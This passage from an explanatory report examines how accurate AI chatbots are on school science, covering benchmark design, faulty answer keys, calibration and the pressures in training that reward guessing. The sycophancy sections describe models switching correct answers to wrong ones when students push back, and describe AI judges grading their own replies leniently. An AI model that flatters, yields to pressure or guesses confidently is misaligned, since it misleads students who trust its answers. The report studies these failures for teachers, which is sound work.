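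Schroeder and colleagues ask whether their questions are too easy or whether models have mastered secondary science. Both are probably true, but the way they selected the questions also contributed to the high scores. They kept a question only if three models accepted its answer, which tends to remove the questions that models find difficult or dispute. The hard set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, by contrast, includes only questions that two programs both got wrong, which lowers scores. Comparing 27% on that test with 98% on the newer one therefore exaggerates eight years of progress.

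The selection may have helped OSS 120b in particular, which was one of the three models on the panel and then scored highest on a test that contained no reference answer it had rejected. The advantage can't be large, though. If OSS 120b had also answered the 44 high school questions on which the panel disagreed, and got them all wrong, its score would have dropped from 98% to about 94%.

OSS 120b does worse on real exams for older students. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a paper about a model trained for Indian entrance exams, includes OSS 120b's scores on two of them. On the 2025 medical school entrance exam, which students take at the end of secondary school, it got 85% overall, with 91% in physics, 88% in chemistry and 82% in biology. On the much harder entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, it got 82% in chemistry but 58% in physics. Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 97% on both school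 benchmarks, got 84% on the medical exam.

On the medical exam, all eight models in the comparison did worst in biology, the subject with the least mathematics, although physics might seem harder for a language model because it involves calculations.

### The strongest models

The table includes none of the strongest models now available. The newest results for those models come mostly from university entrance exams, which students take at about 18. The latest OpenAI and Google models scored 450 out of 450 on South Korea's November 2026 exam, and the best Korean model, from LG, was more than 35 points behind, according to the ZDNet Korea article *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026).

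Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects on Japan's entrance exam in January, with full marks in nine of them, including chemistry. LifePrompt, an AI company, ran that test. It also worked with an education company to test models on the University of Tokyo's harder entrance exam. Models from OpenAI and Google beat the best human score in the most competitive science stream, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*.

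For China's university entrance exam in June, two experienced teachers marked the written answers of eight models without knowing which model had written them. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), by the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, which organised the test, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Spark X2 joint first. Each scored 708 out of 750 in total across Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology. The newspaper pieced the exam together from copies circulating online, so some questions may differ from the real ones. Spark X2 lost marks on one mathematics problem for using a symbol that was correct but came from university mathematics, beyond the school course.

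These tests mostly used the best model or the highest setting available, and a student with a free account may get something weaker. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026), a reporter, informally tested three services on the mathematics and English papers of the Korean exam, but not on science. A paid version of Claude answered all 74 questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right, but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions. It got two wrong and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed.

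The system's accuracy in mathematics was 70%, but its error rate was 4%, because it gave no definite answer to 26% of the questions. For a student who reads answers that no one has checked, this is much better than 70% right and 30% wrong, although the accuracy figure is the same in both cases.

Science olympiads, the international contests for the best school students, are harder than entrance exams. *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded by Gemini 4, scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 physics olympiad, slightly more than the best student. In chemistry, the model scored 48.95 out of 60, well above the gold medal threshold but below the winning student's 57.1.

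The hardest of these tests, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), goes far beyond school science. It contains 50 unpublished problems that physicists contributed from their own research areas. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess and would typically take a world expert up to a day to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search, it solved 46. Because the test has only 50 problems and the model was run once, a score of 49 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 90% to over 99%.

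A model that can solve these problems probably knows why winter is cold. The result is good evidence that the best models now know school physics, but much weaker evidence about other models. On the same problems, with web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21.

School students could encounter some of these errors too. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related research paper instead of using the ones specified. Gemini and GLM used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem. In each case, the model solved part of a well-known problem that looked similar to the one it was given. A chatbot could make the same mistake on a homework question that changes one detail of a textbook example. Without web search, Astra also incorrectly labeled two solvable problems as impossible.

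### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they checked with the physicists who had set those problems, they found that the mistakes were in the physicists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to these problems were all correct.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for this problem systematically in six physics benchmarks at university level and above. Physicists examined questions that a model had apparently got wrong and sorted them by cause: the model was wrong, the marker had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference answer was faulty.

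Three of the benchmarks drew on published exercises and exams. The physicists examined 152 questions from these benchmarks that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The model was at fault in four. In one of the other cases, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the marking program compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit.

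Correcting such faults raised the scores substantially. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 47% to 79%. But the corrected figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, because the researchers removed the faulty ones. For this benchmark and the three based on published material, they checked only the questions the model had been marked wrong on, so it kept its credit wherever it had matched a wrong reference answer. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high, though the original scores were clearly much too low.

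Reference answers in school science are simpler, so fewer of them should be wrong. A language model that marks prose also won't mark an answer wrong because of how an equation is written. It can still mark down a true answer for differing from the reference, as happened with the advice on staying healthy.

When a language model writes the answer key, models can also get credit for wrong answers. The models that wrote, approved and answered Schroeder and colleagues' questions learned from much of the same text, including popular misconceptions. If they share a mistake, the wrong answer goes into the key and every model that repeats it is marked correct. Only the human check could catch this, and it covered about a tenth of the questions.

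Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, a key with 1% of its answers wrong can explain only a small share of the model's apparent errors. OSS 120b lost about 2% of the marks, equivalent to about 45 of 2,228 questions. By the rule of three, up to 28 of the benchmark's reference answers could be wrong, so faults in the key could account for more than half of the model's apparent errors. A science teacher could probably check those 45 or so answers in an afternoon, and would learn more about the model's real error rate than from testing it on another thousand easy questions.

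## Why a test score differs from the error rate students meet

A teacher who hears that a model scored 98% on a school science test may expect 98% of the answers students get from it to be right. That conclusion needs five premises:

- Students use the model that took the test.
- They ask the same kinds of question, in the same proportions.
- They word their questions the way the test did.
- They ask each question once, on its own, and keep the first reply.
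- Whoever judges the replies marks them as the test's marker did.

Most of these are false in ordinary homework, but that doesn't always make the AI less accurate. A chatbot that searches the web may do better than the same model did in a test without search, and plenty of homework is easier than an exam. The teacher can't tell from the score alone whether the AI will do better or worse on homework, or by how much.

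### A different model

First-try error rates in Schroeder and colleagues' test ranged from 2% to about 20%, depending on the model. A teacher who wrongly assumes that students use the best model could underestimate the error rate they meet by a factor of ten. This mistake is easy to make because free and paid accounts often run different models, and suppliers replace models without asking users.

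Even after a careful trial, schools may no longer be able to get the model it tested. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial used LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for tutoring. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models. The report recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro for repeating the trial, but that model is now out of date too. The newer models are probably better, but the trial didn't test them.

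When a school runs an open-weight model on its own laptops, the software often rounds each parameter to fewer digits so that the model fits in memory. This compressed copy has the same name as the original but can give different answers, so the school needs test results for the copy.

### A different mix of questions

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of question, weighted by each kind's share of the questions. If the shares are *w*₁, *w*₂, … and the error rates are *e*₁, *e*₂, …, the overall rate is *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … If a class asks a different mix of questions from the test, the overall rate will usually be different, even if the model does equally well on each kind.

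The share of students' questions on each topic changes during the school year. On high school questions about the Earth's place in the universe, Llama 3.1 8b's error rate was twice its overall rate. A class that spends a few weeks on that unit faces the doubled rate on almost all of its questions during that time.

Some kinds of question don't appear in the test. Many students photograph a worksheet instead of typing it out, and the photograph may include a circuit diagram or a graph. The model has to read the picture before it can reason about it. If it mistakes two bulbs in parallel for two bulbs in series, it can apply the physics correctly and still get the wrong current. A score on typed questions doesn't measure this step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 2% of typed questions and 15% of questions with diagrams wrong, and that a fifth of homework questions have diagrams.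 The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%, more than twice the 2% measured on typed questions.

Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to longer answers. Housari, Rankoussi and colleagues (2026), in *ArSciKids*, collected primary science material in Arabic: 999 experiments from Saudi, Syrian and Jordanian textbooks and 2,167 multiple-choice questions from a Saudi platform. They used it to train small open-weight models further. One of these, Gemma-3-4B, gave the right answer to 96% to 98% of the multiple-choice questions in each band of grades. (It got 100% with all grades together. A combined score should lie between the separate ones, so this one presumably comes from a separate run.)

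The same model, trained on the textbook experiments, also wrote experiments for children to do. Reviewers checked 50 of these from the all-grades version. All 50 had the required sections and read as natural Arabic, but only 70% were scientifically accurate, and the parts fitted together logically in only 60%. With 50 samples, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. For other grade bands and text formats, accuracy ranged from 46% to 74%. Even the top of that range is far below the multiple-choice score. Designing an experiment is harder than picking an option. The model also has only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the main chatbots, so the gap should be smaller for those chatbots.

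ArSciKids had no English version, so it can't show whether students who ask in Arabic get worse answers than students who ask in English. There is reason to expect somewhat worse answers in languages with less training text, and one sign of this appears even in German, which has plenty. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) read the feedback that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote in German for a university statistics exam. GPT-4 occasionally used an English word or a German word that doesn't exist, such as "Datenset" for "Datensatz" (data set). Such slips are harmless in themselves, and current models probably make fewer of them.

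### Different wording

Test questions are complete and tidy, but students' questions often aren't. Misspellings probably matter little, because the text that models learn from contains many of them. Vague questions do more harm, because the model must guess what the teacher meant. For example, a student might type "which ball lands first" without mentioning air resistance.

A question can also contain a student's mistake, as in "why is it colder in winter when we're further from the sun". A good reply has to reject the claim about distance before it explains why winter is colder. Test writers who want questions with clear reference answers tend to leave such questions out, so a model can get 98% on a test without having to correct a mistake in a question.

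Small changes in how a question is presented can greatly affect some models' accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is the most extreme result, and current chatbots should not be expected to vary nearly as much, but it is a reason to test several wordings of each question.

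Even when students use the same wording as the test, the error rate they meet can differ from the test score, because some tests record only a model's most likely answer. Gupta and colleagues asked each question 20 times for this reason. If a model answers a question wrongly 20% of the time, its most likely answer is still right, so such a test marks the question as correct. But if 30 students ask that question, about six of them get a wrong answer.

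### Questions that depend on each other

A worksheet often has several parts, and later parts use results or data from earlier ones. In the statistics exam, one part introduced a new table. In its feedback on the next part, GPT-4 kept using the data from the start of the exercise and so gave 34 of the 70 students wrong values, although it had been given the correct solution. A benchmark of separate questions can't detect this kind of error.

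Students can also dispute a model's answer. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It matters most here when a student objects to a right answer without offering evidence, and the model apologises and switches to a wrong one.

A chatbot can abandon a correct answer when a student objects, for two reasons. A model computes each word from the whole conversation, so an objection changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Companies also train chatbots partly on ratings of their replies. According to research that Gupta and colleagues cite, people who rate replies sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and so do the models that learn from their ratings. Companies can't simply train a model to ignore objections, because a student who has spotted a real error should be able to get it corrected.

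In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematics problems and medical questions. The models went from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66% of 15,345 responses, and from wrong to right in 43.52%. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites this study when it says that models change right answers to wrong ones in about 59% of cases, but SycEval's combined figure of 58.19% counts changes in both directions. *FIGS* (2026), which describes another sycophancy test, criticises SycEval for putting both kinds of change under one label, since a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge has done nothing wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses SycEval's method but counts only changes from right to wrong.

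The figure of 14.66% is too low for a student who wants to know how often a challenge overturns a right answer, though, because its denominator includes responses that were wrong to begin with. At least 43.52% of the responses started out wrong, so at most 56.48% started out right. Dividing 14.66% by 56.48% shows that a challenge overturned at least a quarter of the three models' right answers. The models are now old, and none of the questions came from school science.

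### Sycophancy in a tutoring conversation

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) report the experiment closest to a science classroom. They used language models to prepare 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, including physics, chemistry and biology, and kept 252 for the main test. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the AI tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The student might use impressive language from a more advanced course, appeal to notes or a teacher, or ask the tutor not to say that the answer is wrong. Only the tutor's second reply was scored. It failed if it endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction, but kindness and tact did not count against it.

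GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, failed in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. Their overall rates were almost equal, but they gave way to different kinds of pressure:

| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language from a more advanced course | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

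Across both models, the failure rate was 17.5% in chemistry, about 13% in physics and 10.4% in biology. How confidently the student stated the misconception made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude did worst in chemistry when the student used advanced language, failing 30% of the time. Some of those cases may be less clear than labeled, since a claim that is false in a first chemistry course can be defensible in a later one.

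The experiment had no version in which the student accepted the first reply. Some of the failures could be errors the tutor would have made anyway, so the 14.1% can't be attributed entirely to pressure. The students were also scripts, and real 14-year-olds may object less often or less cleverly.

The result still allows a rough estimate. Suppose a model gets 98% of answers right at first, students object to one right answer in ten, and the model switches to a wrong answer after 14% of those objections. That adds 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.14, or about 1.4 percentage points, to the error rate, raising it from 2% to 3.4%. (This ignores wrong answers that the model corrects after an objection.) If students object more often, sycophancy could cause more of a strong model's errors than initial mistakes do.

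The way a student checks an answer can matter too. Gupta and colleagues compared a bare "are you sure?" with an objection that also named the answer the user believed in. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. Some of the questions came from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, the older set of school science questions. The effect may be much smaller in the large chatbots, but a student who wants a second opinion would be sensible to ask the question again in a new chat and leave out their own answer. Many students who use AI for schoolwork instead give it their finished answer and ask whether it is correct.

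Sycophancy tests are sensitive to wording. Gupta and colleagues took 36 questions that two of the small models had both answered correctly, and moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question. One model then gave way 19 percentage points more often and the other 8 points less often. If a supplier reports a sycophancy rate from only one script, that rate depends on the script as well as the model.

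### A different marker

Kasneci and Kasneci used the two AI models they were testing as the judges. Claude marked 634 of the 4,529 replies as failures and GPT-5.2 marked 120. A report that relied on one judge would have given a failure rate of 14% with Claude or under 3% with GPT-5.2 for the same replies. GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own replies, though it was also lenient towards Claude's.

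The two researchers settled the 530 disagreements themselves and counted 520 of the replies as failures. They also checked a random sample of replies on which the judges agreed, and changed 10 of the 98 usable ones from a pass to a failure. The headline rate of 14.1% includes those 10, but not any similar cases among the roughly 3,900 agreed replies they didn't check. If the sample is typical, the true rate by their own standard is about 23%, though with a sample this small it could be anywhere from 19% to 30%. Other people might judge some of these failures to be tact rather than giving way, particularly as the two researchers had written the definition.

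A teacher will eventually mark the student's answer too, with a particular course and mark scheme in mind. In the statistics exam, GPT-4 corrected ten students for interpreting a figure as 0.3021 euros because the model solution had "30 cents", although a human marker would have accepted either.

### Two audits of real output

Researchers can also estimate an error rate without a benchmark, by reading what a system wrote to students. Two teams have done this. In the UK trial, tutors found factual errors in 5 of 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, or 0.1%. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of statistics feedback, or 7%.

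| | LearnLM's messages | GPT-4's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Aged 13 to 15, maths, UK | First-year university students, statistics, Germany |
| Type of text | Mostly short questions and hints | Explanations of why an answer was right or wrong |
| What the model had | The question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the correct one | The question, the student's answer, the correct answer and the scoring guide |
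| What counted as an error | A factual mistake | Anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner |
| Who looked for errors | Tutors during live sessions, then a second review of the 926 messages they had changed | An examiner for the course read everything, and a colleague checked the flagged items |

This does not mean LearnLM was 50 times as accurate, because many of its messages were questions like "What's 2*x* − 10*x*?", which leave few chances for error. The platform instructed it not to reveal the answer. Its five errors were mostly small confusions about the conversation, such as asking about three numbers when there were two.

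The definition of an error probably matters even more. About a third of the 926 changes that tutors made to LearnLM's messages were to improve "factual or contextual clarity". That is roughly 310 messages, or 8.6% of the total. Most of them weren't wrong, but a reader looking for anything that might confuse a beginner would have flagged some of them. LearnLM's error rate could be anything from 0.1% to more than the 7% in the statistics audit, depending on the definition.

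The count of five could also be too low, because the later review didn't cover the 2,691 messages that tutors approved unchanged. Tutors approved these during live sessions, often while helping several students at once. If they missed an error in 1% of them, the total would be 32 instead of five.

Both models were given the correct answer, which a student typing in a homework question usually doesn't have, so neither figure is an error rate for school science homework. The statistics audit does show that supplying the answer isn't enough to prevent errors, at least with a model from 2023.

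### Obvious errors and silent ones

Herklotz and colleagues group the errors they found by how easily a student could notice them. Some are fairly obvious, such as when GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish in feedback on a table about owners of cats and dogs. A student who wrote 0.3021 euros can work out that the answer was right, although an unsure student might not.

Other errors are hard to notice because the explanation is fluent and plausible. In eight pieces of feedback, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as small, medium and large), with nominal variables, which have unordered categories. In 14 others, it showed one formula for a calculation and explained a different one. A first-year student has little chance of noticing either kind of error. Herklotz and colleagues don't count how many of the 167 errors were this hard to notice, though that number would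 be more useful to a teacher than the total.

Students who answered incorrectly were also roughly four times as likely to get faulty feedback as those who answered correctly. Of the 167 errors, 137 were in feedback on wrong answers and 30 in feedback on right ones, or about 11% and 2.6% of the feedback in each group. This difference is to be expected, since correcting a wrong answer takes more explanation than confirming a right one. An average error rate therefore understates the risk for the students who most need help.

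### What a 2% error rate means for a class

Suppose each of 30 students asks a chatbot five science questions a day, and 2% of the answers are wrong. The class asks 150 questions and gets about three wrong answers a day. If the errors are independent, the class has about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of getting no wrong answers in a day. A single student has about a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a day and about a 40% chance over a five-day week. In a school year of 180 days, each student gets about 18 wrong answers.

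The number of wrong answers a class gets rises in proportion to the error rate and to the number of questions each student asks, which we assume is five a day. At an error rate of 0.5%, the class gets a wrong answer on most days. At 20%, the rate of the weakest model in Schroeder and colleagues' test, it gets 30 a day.

The average doesn't show whether wrong answers are scattered across the class or shared by everyone, and this matters to the teacher. Suppose that all 30 students ask the model the same five homework questions each day and get three wrong answers between them on average. If the errors are random slips, they usually fall on different students and different questions, and a student with a wrong answer will often find that a neighbour's answer differs. If the model instead gets the same questions wrong every time, the average is still three a day, but on about nine days in ten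 nobody gets a wrong answer, and on the tenth all 30 students get the same one.

A teacher who reads the homework will notice 30 copies of the same mistake and can correct it for the whole class in one lesson. If nobody reads it, a shared error is more dangerous than errors that differ between students, because students who check with each other will find that they agree.

Real errors fall between these extremes. In the statistics audit, 13 of the 38 tasks produced no faulty feedback, while two tasks produced 64 of the 167 errors. On each of those two, a little under half of the students got wrong information. A teacher can't tell from an overall score which questions the chatbot will get wrong this often, but can find out by asking the chatbot the students use each of next week's homework questions several times.

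## Whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy

A student who asks a chatbot a homework question usually gets one reply and has to decide whether to believe it. That would be easier if wrong replies came with some sign of doubt. A system's *confidence* is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, whether it computes that estimate internally or expresses it in words.

### Calibration is different from accuracy

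A system is perfectly *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. It gets 90% of answers right when it is 90% confident, 60% when 60% confident, and so on. In symbols, P(right | confidence = *c*) = *c* for every *c*. The idea comes from weather forecasting. The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, cites a 1982 definition by the statistician Philip Dawid, under which it should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

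A calibrated system can still be inaccurate. If a chatbot gets 60% of questions right and labels every answer "60% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help a student tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A chatbot that is 98% accurate and labels every answer "100% sure" has a calibration error of only two percentage points, but all its wrong answers are labeled "100% sure" too.

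A student needs a system with *discrimination*, meaning that it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The one human tester got only 70.5% of the questions right but had a Brier score of 0.105, among the top three. Someone with the same accuracy who gave 70.5% confidence for every answer would also be calibrated, but would score 0.208. The tester did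 much better by being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration as the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

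Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers at 95% confidence and gets 78 of them right, which is 97.5%. It gives the other 20 at 90% confidence and gets 14 right, which is 70%. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06.

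Overall, average confidence is 94% and accuracy is 92%. The gap is only 2 points because the slight underconfidence in the large group offsets part of the overconfidence in the small one. But a student who gets one of the 20 answers at 90% confidence has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer, not the 10% they would expect from that confidence level.

The result also depends on the grouping. Many studies use ten groups, each ten percentage points wide. If 90% and 95% fall into the same group, the error in this example drops from 0.06 to 0.02, although the chatbot's answers haven't changed. ECE figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

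This chatbot's confidence is poorly calibrated but still useful. Six of its eight wrong answers are among the 20 with lower confidence, so a student who checked only those 20 would find most of the errors. The AUROC is 0.80.

### Probabilities inside the model

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The first uses the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability of each option's letter and take the highest as the confidence. Measuring confidence in a written explanation is harder, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is spread across them.

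The first stage of training tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. If a model's high probabilities were all a little too high, lowering them would improve its predictions of the training text, so training lowers them. Later training can undo this. The OpenAI paper reprints graphs from 2023 in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred replies) and much less closely afterwards.

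*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model put more than 99% on its chosen answer for 68.9% of the English medical questions, and got only 65.6% of those right. *Temperature scaling*, which pulls all of a model's probabilities towards an even split by the same rule, removed most of the calibration error. With two possible outcomes, the rule divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 2 turns 95% (odds of 19 to 1) into 81% (about 4.4 to 1).

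A second model, Jais, had low calibration error after the correction because its confidence was then nearly the same for almost every question, close to its overall accuracy. Its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.60, so its confidence was little help in identifying wrong answers.

Students normally can't see these probabilities, since the main chatbots show only the text. A school that runs an open-weight model could have its software compute and display them.

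### Confidence in words or numbers

A student can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often it is right. Stressing this weakness helps the paper's case for another kind of model, but some evidence fits the argument. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, as people do.

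The same study found a strong relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, but stated confidence varied too little with the difficulty of the question. On one set of estimation questions, the models had a 92% chance of being right when the allowed margin was 20 years, but reported 80.5% confidence. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, rounded less and gave more informative confidence figures.

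Models' reported confidence tracks their accuracy fairly well on exams. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams in science and other subjects, models got over 90% of answers right when they reported low uncertainty, and accuracy fell steadily as reported uncertainty rose. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models on marking student work instead of answering questions. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the other signals compared, but it was still off by a fair amount, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.142 for larger models and 0.197 for smaller ones.

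This is the easiest of the three signals for a student to see, though most replies include no number unless the student asks for one. Asking is risky, because some models abandon a right answer when a user questions it.

### Agreement between repeated answers

The third signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If nine out of ten replies give the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause of winter and one gives distance from the Sun, agreement is 90%. Software can measure this automatically by grouping the replies by meaning.

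Agreement between a system's answers works best as a measure of confidence when a question has one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared questions with one correct answer to questions with up to six. As the number of correct answers increased, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but a confidence score based on agreement in meaning fell from 60.8 to 45.2. Similarly, if a system answers "Name a renewable source of energy" with "wind", "solar" and "tidal" on different attempts, the differences lower its agreement score even though every answer is correct.

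Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree also misses errors that the model makes every time. Llama 3.1 8b seems to repeat most of its errors on the school science benchmark in this way.

A student can check whether a chatbot answers a question consistently without special software, by asking again in a new chat or by comparing replies with classmates who use the same chatbot. Few students are likely to do this ten times for one worksheet question.

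### Calibration on school science questions

The best direct evidence from school science comes from Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen ran eleven open-weight models on one laptop and asked each for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The 1,271 multiple-choice test questions came from the Challenge Set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Five of the models show the pattern:

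| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

The larger models are better calibrated because they are more accurate, which brings their accuracy closer to a stated confidence that hardly changes between models. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model, including those that did no better than guessing. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore not enough to show that the larger models have learned to rate their own answers.

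Gemma 3 12B got about 137 of the questions wrong. A student who checked its less confident answers for mistakes would find about as many as by checking the same number of answers at random.

Corrections don't solve this. Shen used 200 practice questions to fit a correction that, unlike temperature scaling, can lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. It cut the ECE of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030. Roughly speaking, the corrected model gives each answer a one in four chance of being right. That is accurate, but the correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't make the wrong ones easier to find.

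Shen also asked whether a model could answer alone when its confidence was above some threshold and pass the other questions to a person. The rule had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate below a set limit. On the science questions, only the two larger Qwen models in the table qualified with a limit of 20%, and no model qualified with a limit of 10%. This is partly because 200 practice questions are too few. A model that gets 16 of 200 wrong has a measured error rate of 8%, but its true rate could be as high as about 12%.

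The thresholds set on the science questions also failed when Shen applied them to TruthfulQA, a general test that uses common misconceptions as tempting wrong answers. All five models in this check exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Many school science questions, including the one about winter, also invite misconceptions, so a threshold that works on ordinary exam questions may be too lenient for them.

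At least two other recent papers use the same science questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports calibration for several small open-weight models, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes the questions in a wider comparison of confidence measures. There seem to be no published calibration figures for the written explanations that students get from today's main chatbots, which is the case that matters most here. The models behind these chatbots are far larger than Shen's, and the results from other subjects suggest that their confidence is more informative.

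### Why models guess

In the OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model can be calibrated and still produce false statements. If the training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, a calibrated model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The chatbot's software then picks one and prints it as a plain statement, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

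They also derive a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Few school science facts are that rare, so this explains errors about obscure facts better than errors on ordinary homework questions.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing raises its average score whenever *p* is above zero. A company that picks the version of its model with the best test scores will tend to pick one that guesses. The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found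 that nine give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth may give some. Schroeder and colleagues' school science benchmark also gives no credit for abstaining.

Scoring models only by accuracy hides how often they give wrong answers instead of abstaining. In OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

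### A scoring rule that rewards doubt

The remedy in the OpenAI paper is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost *k* points. Answering with confidence *p* then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Setting *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes that threshold equal to a chosen confidence *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above *t*.

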